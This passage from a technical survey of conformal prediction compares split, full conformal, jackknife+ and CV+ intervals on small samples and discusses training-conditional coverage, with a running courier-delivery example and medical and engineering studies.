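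If the firm uses thinning to train and calibrate on every row, its interval is too wide. The firm has 100 deliveries and 30 features, with noise of variance 1 in units of ten minutes. It thins each delivery time with τ = 1, fits the model to the first copies and computes calibration errors on the second. Those errors have a variance of 2.6, of which 2 comes from the doubled noise and 2 × 30/100 = 0.6 from the estimated weights. A new delivery's error has a variance of only 1 + 2 × 30/69 = 1.87, so the threshold is too high. The interval is ±26.5 minutes and covers about 95% instead of 90%. The best ordinary split averaged ±22.0 minutes.

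If the firm knows σ, it can subtract the extra noise, which leaves a variance of 1.6. Coverage then drops to about 87%, because the calibration rows have the same features as the training rows and the model predicts better there than at a new point. The rank argument doesn't apply to either version. A firm that knew its noise was normal, with a standard deviation of ten minutes around a linear model, could instead train on all 100 deliveries and calculate the correct interval of about ±19.7 minutes without using any calibration errors.

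Choosing among prediction models does not require thinning either, since the exact method in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* adds no noise.

Thinning is more useful when the cases of interest are already in the data. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (2026) deals with surveys that give one rough estimate, with known variance, for each small region. The regions differ, no new ones will be added, and holding out a region removes the only direct evidence about it. Thinning splits each estimate into two copies, so the analyst can fit a model to one copy from every region and check it against the other.

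## Which methods give the shortest valid intervals from small samples

A firm that wants prediction intervals from 100 deliveries can split them into training and calibration sets, run full conformal prediction, leave deliveries out in turn, or add a margin for stability. On ordinary data all of these methods usually come close to their target coverage, so the main difference is interval width. In most published comparisons, the methods that avoid splitting give shorter intervals. The advantage ranges from almost nothing to more than a factor of two, though in one range of cases the split method gives shorter intervals.

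### Least squares with a growing number of features

Barber and colleagues drew 100 training cases with d independent standard normal features, with d running from 5 to 200 in steps of 5. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise with variance 1, and the squared weights summed to 10 for every d. They fitted the weights by least squares, and when many sets of weights fit the data exactly, they used the smallest. For each d they built 90% intervals, measured coverage and width on 100 new cases, and averaged over 50 repetitions. The split method trained on 50 cases and calibrated on the other 50.

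Only jackknife+ and the split method stayed at about 90% coverage for every number of features. With 100 or more features, the model fits its training data exactly, so intervals based on training errors covered none of the new answers. With more than 100, the full conformal intervals were infinite. Barber and colleagues cut these to the range of the observed answers, but they were still wide and covered almost every new answer. The jackknife-minmax interval typically covered more than 90%.

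With far fewer than 100 features, the plain jackknife had nearly the same coverage and width as jackknife+, but at 100 features its coverage fell to about 50%. At that point, adding the hundredth observation makes the model worse. With 100 observations and 100 weights, only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and it is usually very large in some direction in which the features hardly vary. With one observation left out, many sets of weights fit, and the smallest of them gives steadier predictions. The jackknife centres its interval on the full model's erratic prediction but takes the width from the leave-one-out models. Jackknife+ uses the leave-one-out models for both, which kept coverage at 90% with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's. At 200 features, leaving out one observation barely matters, and the two methods agree again.

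Interval width follows the error of the underlying model, which can be calculated for this design. With n training cases and d features, the error variance on a new case is 1 + d/(n − d − 1) when there are fewer features than cases, as in the courier example. When there are more features than cases, it is 1 + n/(d − n − 1) + 10(1 − n/d), where the last term comes from the part of the true weights that the data cannot determine. The table gives the square root of this variance for n = 99, the number of training cases used for each jackknife+ prediction, and n = 50, the number used for each split prediction.

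| Features (d) | Trained on 99 cases | Trained on 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| 45 | 1.36 | 3.50 |
| 50 | 1.43 | infinite |
| 95 | 5.72 | 2.62 |
| 100 | infinite | 2.65 |
| 200 | 2.65 | 2.97 |

Least squares performs worst when the number of features is close to the number of training cases. The split method trained on half as much data as the other methods, so its interval width peaked near 50 features, while theirs peaked near 100. Barber and colleagues attribute the early peak to the smaller training set and do not count it as evidence against splitting. By the same reasoning, the split method's model has smaller errors than the others between about 85 and 120 features.

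Few people would use plain least squares in that range, since predicting the same number for every case would give an error of 3.32, lower than the 5.72 in the table. The rows with few features are more relevant to practice, and in those rows the larger training set always does better.

### Three real data sets with 200 observations

Barber and colleagues also compared the methods on real data:

- crime rates in 1,994 communities, with 99 features
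- comments on 52,397 blog posts, with 280 features
- the use of medical services by 33,005 people, with 107 features

The experiments drew 200 cases from each data set for training and calibration, tested on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. They used ridge regression, a random forest of 20 trees and a small neural network. They left out full conformal prediction because it needed too much computing.

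The jackknife and jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90%, while intervals based on training errors covered too little in some settings and jackknife-minmax generally covered too much. The usual order from narrowest to widest was jackknife, jackknife+, CV+ with ten folds, and split conformal prediction. This order matches the number of cases used to train each model, which is 200 for the jackknife's central prediction, 199 for jackknife+, 180 for CV+ and 100 for split conformal prediction. Where the learning algorithm was less stable, jackknife+ intervals were slightly wider than jackknife intervals and covered slightly more.

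The split method's intervals were sometimes about as narrow as those of jackknife+ and sometimes clearly wider. Barber and colleagues suggest that splitting does little harm when the best available model is simple and the data set is large, and that avoiding it helps more as the model becomes more complex relative to the sample size.

Using an even split probably exaggerates the gap between split conformal prediction and jackknife+. For the courier firm, with 100 deliveries and 30 features, the interval is ±27.1 minutes with an even split, ±22.0 with the best split and about ±20 with jackknife+, so using the best split removes about 70% of the gap. Nobody has repeated the comparison on the three real data sets with the splits that *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* recommends.

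### Penalised regression with 100 observations

The simulations in which Lee and Zhang compared their stability method with a split of 70 training and 30 calibration points show how small its advantage in average length was. For a linear relationship and a penalised regression, 100 runs at a 90% target gave these results:

| Method | Coverage | Average length | Standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|---|
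| Full conformal | 89.6% | 3.30 | 0.26 |
| Stability margin | 91.0% | 3.44 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal | 90.3% | 3.46 | 0.51 |

The stability method's advantage in average length is less than 1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in 100 runs. When the true relationship was nonlinear, the split intervals were slightly shorter on average (3.81 against 3.83). With stochastic gradient descent, the stability method's intervals were shorter by 0.4% in the linear case and 1.7% in the nonlinear one. Its clear advantage is that the length of its intervals varied half as much from one data set to the next.

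With normal errors of variance 1, a threshold from 30 calibration points gives an average interval length of about 3.43 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, even if the model is perfect. The split method's results were almost exactly the same, so its disadvantage came from the small calibration set and not from training on 70 points instead of 100.

When Lee and Zhang held out 100 cases for testing on the Boston housing and diabetes data, all methods covered between 89% and 91% of cases. The split intervals were also longer and more variable on these data.

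One way to reduce the variation from random splitting is to build 95% intervals from 30 different splits and keep the values that lie in more than half of them. The probability that at least half of the intervals miss the true value is at most twice the miss rate of a single interval, so the combined interval has at least 90% coverage. In tests, the widths became steadier, but coverage was generally above the target. This is expected because intervals from the same data tend to miss the same cases, so the miss rate rarely doubles. The method also needs 30 model fits.

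### When each observation is a slow simulation

Hatstatt and colleagues tested their polynomial models on two standard formulas that stand in for slow simulations. The Ishigami function has three inputs and curves strongly, and the borehole function gives the flow of water through a borehole from eight inputs. They first fitted all polynomial terms up to a fixed degree to 200 simulated runs, which meant 56 terms for the Ishigami function and 45 for the borehole function. They then used an algorithm to select about 22 terms for the Ishigami function and 27 for the borehole function from 40 runs. Each experiment had 100 repetitions and 1,000 test points.

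Full conformal prediction and jackknife+ came close to their target coverage in all four experiments. Their median widths were close to that of a reference interval from a model trained on the same runs and calibrated on a million extra ones, although the jackknife+ intervals were somewhat too wide for the Ishigami function with 40 runs. A bootstrap method, which refits the model to resampled data and reports the spread of the predictions, gave intervals that were too narrow to reach the target coverage. That spread measures how much the model changes with the data, but not any error that all the refitted models share.

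The methods differed more in how their interval widths varied between inputs than in their typical width. Jackknife+ intervals had almost the same width everywhere, and that width was uncorrelated with the model's error. Full conformal intervals were wider at inputs where the data were less informative about the answer, and their width had a modest positive correlation with the error. For least squares, this widening follows from the factor 1 + h in the courier example, since h is larger for unusual cases.

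Computing time was not an obstacle. For 1,000 new cases on a laptop, jackknife+ took 0.5 to 1.1 seconds. Full conformal prediction took about 0.6 seconds with a fixed set of terms and 5.6 to 6.7 seconds with selected terms. These times depend on algebraic shortcuts for this kind of model, but they are tiny if one simulation run takes hours.

The study does not show how much an ordinary split would have lost, because its reference interval uses a million runs, far more than a slow simulator could produce. With 40 runs, the loss would probably have been large. Setting aside 19 of them leaves 21 for training, fewer than the number of terms the algorithm selected. Setting aside nine leaves 31, but the width then depends on a single calibration error.

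### Rounding and computing time in other small studies

*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) compares split and full conformal prediction for outcomes between 0 and 1, such as proportions. It reports that full conformal prediction typically gives narrower intervals but requires much more computation.

In a very small sample, split conformal intervals can be wider than full conformal intervals partly because rounding raises their coverage above the target. With 50 observations and a 90% target, an even split leaves 25 calibration points, which gives coverage of 24/26, or 92.3%. Full conformal prediction ranks all 50 observations and gives 46/51, or 90.2%. With normal errors, the split method's average threshold is about 1.85 standard deviations with 25 calibration points and 1.70 with 29, so moving four observations from training to calibration would lower the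 threshold by 8%.

Rounding can also push the guaranteed coverage of full conformal prediction above the target when the whole sample is tiny. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) estimates what would have happened to a treated unit, such as a region that adopted a new policy, from units that stayed untreated. For N units and an allowed miss rate γ, its guaranteed coverage is 1 − ⌊γN⌋/N, where the brackets mean rounding down. At γ = 0.1, the guarantee is 90% with 20 units but 94.7% with 19.

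The same paper uses full conformal prediction only for estimators that predict one date at a time. For estimators that predict a whole path, the method would have to search over candidate values for all the dates jointly. Even though the sample was small, this would have taken too much computing time, so the paper uses jackknife+ for those estimators.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* reports 2025 experiments with a polynomial regression trained on 200 points. Full conformal prediction took about ten times as long as fitting the split method's interval model and predicting with it, and 2,000 to 4,000 times as long as predicting with that model once it had been fitted. The extra time is negligible for a hospital that predicts for a few patients a day, but not for a web service that answers thousands of requests a second.

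The split method also does well when the model has the right form. In simulations, *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) found that full conformal prediction, the split method and a method based on transforming the data all reached 90% coverage. The split method, with least squares as its model, gave the least efficient two-sided intervals when the outcome depended on the exponential of one feature, but the paper concludes that it is likely to be an excellent choice when the true relationship is linear or polynomial. A model with the right form and few weights learns most of what it can from little data, so training on the held-out cases as well would have improved it little.

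### The effect of the target level

Most of these experiments used a 90% target. Splitting widens intervals more at higher targets, because the minimum size of the calibration set grows. The next table shows approximate half-widths for the courier firm, in minutes, with 100 deliveries, 30 features and normal errors. The split column uses the best division between training and calibration data at each target.

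| Target coverage | Split conformal | Calibration deliveries | Jackknife+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±22.0 | 19 | ±20 |
| 95% | ±27.2 | 19 | ±24 |
| 98% | ±39.5 | 49 | ±29 |
| 99% | infinite | 99 | ±33 |

At the 98% level, the firm must calibrate on 49 deliveries, which leaves 51 to estimate 30 weights. The split interval is then more than a third wider than the jackknife+ interval. At the 99% level, only jackknife+ of the two methods gives a finite interval, although its proven coverage is 98%.

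Larger samples weaken this effect. In the Boston house-price experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the split method gave the narrower interval at 99%. It used 99 calibration examples, the minimum for that level, and still had 382 for training.

### Comparisons at equal proven coverage

Nearly all these studies run each method at α = 0.1 and compare the widths. At that setting, the split method and full conformal prediction have a proven coverage of at least 90%, jackknife+ of at least 80%, and ten-fold CV+ with 200 observations of at least 71%. The plain jackknife has no guarantee without further assumptions. Jackknife+ and CV+ may therefore give shorter intervals partly because their guarantees are weaker. A fairer test for someone who needs a proven 90% would run jackknife+ at α = 0.05, but none of the studies above does so.

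In a rough calculation based on the simulation design of Barber and colleagues, with 100 observations, jackknife+ at α = 0.05 has a threshold of about 2.0 times its model's error, and an even split at α = 0.1 has a threshold of about 1.69 times its model's error. After accounting for the models' errors, the even split gives shorter intervals up to about 20 features. Choosing the best division for each number of features extends this to about 60. In that range, jackknife+ gives narrower intervals only if users accept its usual coverage instead of a proven 90%.

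Full conformal prediction needs no such adjustment. For the courier firm it gives intervals of about ±20 minutes with proven 90% coverage, narrower than those from the best split or from jackknife+ at α = 0.05. Its advantage is harder to judge for random forests and neural networks, since Barber and colleagues left it out of their tests on real data. Tailor and colleagues got much shorter intervals for neural networks on small data sets, but their approximation has no coverage guarantee. No study above compares exact full conformal prediction, jackknife+ at α = 0.05 and a well-chosen split on real data sets of 100 observations or fewer.

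## Whether coverage on average is enough

A firm that calibrates on 19 of its 100 deliveries can promise 90% coverage on average over all the sets of deliveries it might have collected. But it has only one set, and it will use the threshold from that set for every parcel until it recalibrates. If the 19 calibration errors are unusually small, the intervals for all those parcels will be too short to give 90% coverage.

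This firm cares about training-conditional coverage, the share of future cases that the one predictor it has will cover. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case that a 90% marginal guarantee allows, in which one data set in ten produces intervals that never contain the answer and the other nine produce intervals that always do.

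Training-conditional coverage is still an average over new cases. A guarantee for each parcel, given its features, would be stronger, but Bian and Barber cite proofs that no distribution-free method can give one when the features are continuous.

### The exact scatter of the split method

For split conformal prediction, it is possible to calculate how far a single predictor may stray. Take the trained model as fixed, and let s be the score that 80% of new cases do not exceed. The predictor covers less than 80% exactly when its threshold lies below s, which happens when at least k of the m calibration scores lie below s. Each score does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others, so the answer is a binomial probability. Doing this for every coverage level gives the whole distribution. If scores have no ties,

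coverage ~ Beta(k, m+1−k),

which has mean k/(m+1) and variance k(m+1−k)/((m+1)²(m+2)). The quality of the model and the distribution of the data do not enter. With ties, low coverage is no more likely than this.

| Calibration points (m) | Law at a 90% target | Standard deviation, in points | Chance of coverage below 85% | Chance below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Beta(9, 1) | 9.0 | 23% | 13% |
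| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 6.5 | 20% | 8% |
| 29 | Beta(27, 3) | 5.4 | 17% | 5% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 3.0 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 0.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 19 calibration deliveries, about one firm in twelve ends up with a "90%" interval that covers less than 80% of its parcels.

*On the universal distribution of the coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) proves that the law also holds for exchangeable data that are not independent, if coverage means the long-run share of future cases covered. The proof uses an urn that starts with k black balls and m+1−k gray ones. Each new case corresponds to drawing a ball, black for covered and gray for missed, and returning it with another of the same colour. With nine calibration deliveries and k = 9, the urn starts with nine black balls and one gray, so the first parcel has a 10% chance of a miss. If it is missed,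 two of the eleven balls are gray, and the second parcel's chance of a miss is 18%. Misses cluster because every parcel shares the same threshold.

Marques simulated 10,000 data sets with a random forest, ten calibration points and an 80% coverage target, and measured coverage on 1,000 new cases each time. The lowest coverage for any data set was 22.9%. Marques calculates that a user needs 860 calibration points to keep coverage within two percentage points of 90% with 95% probability.

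### Asking for more than the average

A user who knows the distribution of coverage can pick a higher threshold. Suppose the firm wants to be 90% sure that its predictor covers at least 90% of parcels. If it uses the largest of m calibration errors as its threshold, coverage falls below 90% only when all m errors are below the 90th percentile of errors on new parcels. This has probability 0.9^m, so the firm needs at least 22 calibration points to keep it to 10% or less. Being 95% sure of 95% coverage takes 59 points, and being 95% sure of 99% coverage takes 299. A finite interval with 90%, 95% or 99% coverage on average needs only 9, 19 or 99 points, respectively.

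Bian and Barber trace such guarantees to work by Wilks in 1941 and Wald in 1943 on "tolerance limits", which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. With more calibration points than the minimum, the user takes the lowest position k for which

P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ m − k) ≤ δ,

where δ is the accepted risk that the predictor falls short. With 99 points and α = δ = 0.1, this is position 94 instead of 90.

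The higher threshold makes intervals conservative on average, beyond the effect of rounding. With 22 calibration points, average coverage is 22/23, or 95.7%. If the courier firm trained on 78 of its 100 deliveries and calibrated on the other 22, its intervals would average about ±28 minutes with normal errors. The best ordinary split gave ±22.0, and full conformal prediction gave about ±20. For this firm, guarding against an unlucky calibration set therefore adds about 6 minutes to each side of the interval, more than the 2 or so added by splitting the data.

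*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* proposes the same kind of adjustment for engineers who replace slow simulations with learned models. These engineers often need to calibrate separately for each region of, for example, an aircraft's surface, and some regions have few data points. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and software uses the Beta law to find the position. In the paper's example with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, nearly half of ordinary predictors cover less than 90%, and about one in ten covers less than 86%.

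The calculation also works in reverse for an existing predictor. With 90% confidence, an ordinary 90% interval from 19 calibration points covers at least 81% of cases, and one from 99 points covers at least 86%. If the adjusted intervals are too wide, the paper suggests lowering either the coverage or the confidence requirement. Being 80% sure of 90% coverage takes at least 16 points, and being 90% sure of 85% coverage takes at least 15. The adjustment hardly matters with large calibration sets. With 1,000 points and α = δ = 0.1, it moves the cutoff from the 901st smallest calibration score to the 913th.

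Much of the literature instead uses a simpler bound, under which the miss rate exceeds α + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. It is convenient for proofs but too loose for small samples. With this bound, being 90% sure of 90% coverage requires about 135 calibration points for a finite interval, instead of 22.

### The link to binomial confidence intervals

The same binomial sums give the confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934 for an unknown proportion. Suppose the firm has fixed its interval at ±30 minutes in a contract, then checks 22 fresh deliveries and finds none outside it. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for the miss rate is then 9.9%, with 90% confidence. This matches the calculation above, where 22 points were just enough to be 90% sure of a miss rate of at most 10%.

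The two guarantees nevertheless differ, as Coppola and Mazo (2025) explain in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*. A confidence interval estimates a fixed quantity, such as the miss rate of ±30 minutes, whereas the conformal guarantee concerns a set that changes with the calibration data. Coppola and Mazo wrote their note because several papers on the safety of control systems had used the conformal guarantee as if it were a confidence interval.

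In Coppola and Mazo's example, a system is unsafe with unknown probability b. The score is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, and there are two calibration runs. At a suitable setting, the prediction set contains both outcomes if both runs were unsafe, and only "safe" otherwise. The theory guarantees that the set has coverage of at least 50% with probability at least 25%. Suppose b is 60%. Both runs are unsafe 36% of the time, and coverage is then 100%. Otherwise it is 40%. The guarantee holds, since 36% is more than 25%, but only because the set is sometimes trivial. An engineer who sees one safe run and one unsafe run therefore cannot use the guarantee to conclude, at any confidence level, that b is at most 50%. To bound b, Coppola and Mazo recommend the classical intervals.

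They also warn that the user must choose the confidence levels before seeing the calibration data. A firm that tries several levels and reports the one with the most attractive interval loses the guarantee.

### The medical objection

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size (*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, 2025). The marginal guarantee averages over calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates once, or rarely, and then uses the same threshold for many patients. Kladny and colleagues fear that clinicians who read "valid for any sample size" will settle for a small calibration set, and that this will harm patients.

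They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types, two of them associated with cancer. They trained the model on 10,000 images, calibrated it many times on small sets, and measured the coverage of each calibrated version on separate images. With ten calibration images, average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory requires, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. In their results, this shortfall disappeared at 200 calibration images.

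The main reply is that the guarantee is true as stated, which Kladny and colleagues accept, and that the scatter they found is expected. With ten calibration points, the threshold is the largest score, so under the Beta law the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. A hospital can calculate this before labeling any images and use it to decide how many to label.

Kladny and colleagues do mention the guarantee for a single calibration set, but consider it informative only when the set is very large. Whether it must be that large depends on what the hospital wants. Keeping coverage close to 90%, neither much higher nor much lower, does take hundreds of images. If the hospital needs only a lower limit, 22 images are enough to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage, though the prediction sets will be larger. With 200 images and no adjustment, it can be 90% sure of at least 87% coverage.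 Kladny and colleagues also say their criticism does not apply to methods that build in a confidence level.

Their objection is strongest against the way people present the method. The average is the right figure for a regulator who oversees a thousand clinics, each with its own calibration set, and wants to know how many patients overall get prediction sets that contain the right answer. But with ten calibration images per clinic, about 200 of those clinics would cover less than 85% of their patients, and none of them could tell from the guarantee alone that it was one of the 200.

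### Methods that reuse the training data

The calculation for the split method relies on the calibration scores being independent once the model is fixed. Bian and Barber point out that the scores in full conformal prediction and jackknife+ are not independent in this way, because each observation helps train the models that score the others. They prove that neither method can guarantee training-conditional coverage without further assumptions.

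Their proof uses an algorithm that assigns each delivery one of 100 marks on a dial based on its features, with all marks equally likely. To predict a delivery's time, the algorithm adds the marks of all deliveries in its training data, wrapping around the dial as needed, and subtracts that delivery's own mark. If the result lands in a bad zone of about ten marks, the prediction is absurdly large. Otherwise it is 0. The algorithm is symmetric, so full conformal prediction keeps its marginal coverage.

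In full conformal prediction, the training data include the new delivery. Subtracting its mark leaves the total for the old deliveries, which is the same for every new parcel. With probability of about 10%, that total lies in the bad zone, and every future parcel gets the absurd prediction. Subtracting each old delivery's own mark scatters the results around the dial, so about 90% of the old deliveries get the prediction 0 and have ordinary errors. The threshold is then also an ordinary error, so the intervals miss practically every new parcel. If the total lies outside the bad zone, the intervals cover nearly every parcel. This split is the worst case that marginal coverage allows. A mirror-image algorithm makes jackknife+ fail in the same way, by making the leave-one-out errors small and the predictions for new parcels absurd.

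The miss rate is at least 1 − 1/n² with probability at least α − 6√(log n/n). At α = 0.1, this lower bound on the probability is positive only above about 38,000 observations, so the theorem gives no information about small samples. Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, call the algorithm "quite unnatural", and Bian and Barber agree that it is extremely unrealistic.

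CV+ does better in theory. Within a fold, the errors are independent given the model that did not train on it. For K folds of m observations each, Bian and Barber proved that the miss rate is at most

2α + √(2 log(K/δ)/m)

with probability at least 1−δ, for any algorithm. With 10,000 observations, five folds and α = δ = 0.1, the limit is 26%. With the courier firm's 100 deliveries it is 83%, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

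They also simulated an ordinary method, ridge regression with a tiny penalty, on 500 observations. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the miss rates of full conformal prediction and jackknife+ stayed close enough to 10% across 200 trials that the scatter was harmless. With 500 features, these rates varied widely and were far above 10% in a large share of trials. The split method trained on 250 observations, so its model was most erratic with 250 features, but its miss rate stayed near 10% there too. CV+ with 20 folds covered more than the intended 90% of cases at 500 features. Barber and colleagues had found that jackknife+ covered about 90% of cases on average even with as many features as observations, but that average did not show the scatter between data sets.

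### What stability restores

Full conformal prediction and jackknife+ fail in these examples because one more observation can change the predictions drastically. Bian and Barber conjectured that a stable algorithm would avoid the problem. Liang and Barber confirmed this in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*.

In their proof, Liang and Barber add M hypothetical cases to the n in hand. If M is large, the share of the extra cases that the intervals miss is close to the predictor's true miss rate. Liang and Barber then compare the models behind the intervals with models also trained on the extra cases. With these larger training sets, old and extra cases are exchangeable, so the usual ranking argument applies. The two sets of models make similar predictions if the algorithm is stable, but it must be stable under M changes to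 the training data at once, not just one as in the marginal results. For large samples, Liang and Barber show that stability under a single change is enough.

The result holds for slightly widened intervals. As with the marginal bounds, jackknife+ doesn't need the widening if the answer has a bounded density. The same argument does not work for full conformal prediction, because its prediction set may not be an interval, and a small change in the threshold could make the set much larger.

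The finite-sample bound is weak. Even for a perfectly stable algorithm, it allows the miss rate to exceed α by more than 3√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with a probability of up to 3δ. With 100 deliveries and 90% confidence, this limits the miss rate only to 49%, while the split method limits it to 19% using 19 of those deliveries for calibration.

Later work sharpens the picture in several directions:

- Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*, assume a stronger form of stability that ridge regression satisfies for bounded data. Their excess miss rate shrinks like 1/√n, against n to the power −1/5 for Liang and Barber's bound, and they need no widening. But it grows with the number of features p, through a term of order √(p log p/n), so it is of little use with 30 features and 100 deliveries unless the penalty is very heavy.
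- *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* shows that with a stable algorithm and leave-one-out scores, full conformal prediction, jackknife+, the plain jackknife and cross-conformal prediction with single-observation folds all have the same guarantee in the large-sample limit.
- *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) has a result for models trained in sequence. The coverage of the predictor in hand is about 1−2α without any stability condition and about 1−α with one.

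Gibbs and Candès studied penalised linear regression in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. The estimated weights do not converge, yet the training-conditional coverage of full conformal prediction converges to the target. The coverage of intervals built from training errors stays a fixed amount below the target. In simulations with 200 observations, this shortfall was already visible with 10 or 20 features, while full conformal prediction stayed close to 90%. The results differ from Bian and Barber's simulation because of the penalty. At 500 observations, Gibbs and Candès's penalty would be about 500,000 times as heavy as Bian and Barber's. Gibbs and Candès also proved that the user may choose the strength of the penalty from the old data alone, even though this treats the new case differently, as long as the strength stays away from zero.

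On ordinary problems, coverage can vary less with methods that reuse data than with the split method. For the courier firm's least-squares model with 30 features, a rough calculation puts the standard deviation of jackknife+ coverage at three to four percentage points, compared with 6.5 for a split with 19 calibration deliveries, because jackknife+ uses all 100 errors to set the threshold. A separate calibration set still lets the firm calculate this variation in advance for any model and raise the threshold to guard against it. This is an advantage over marginal coverage alone, and full conformal prediction and jackknife+ can match it only for algorithms that have been proved stable.
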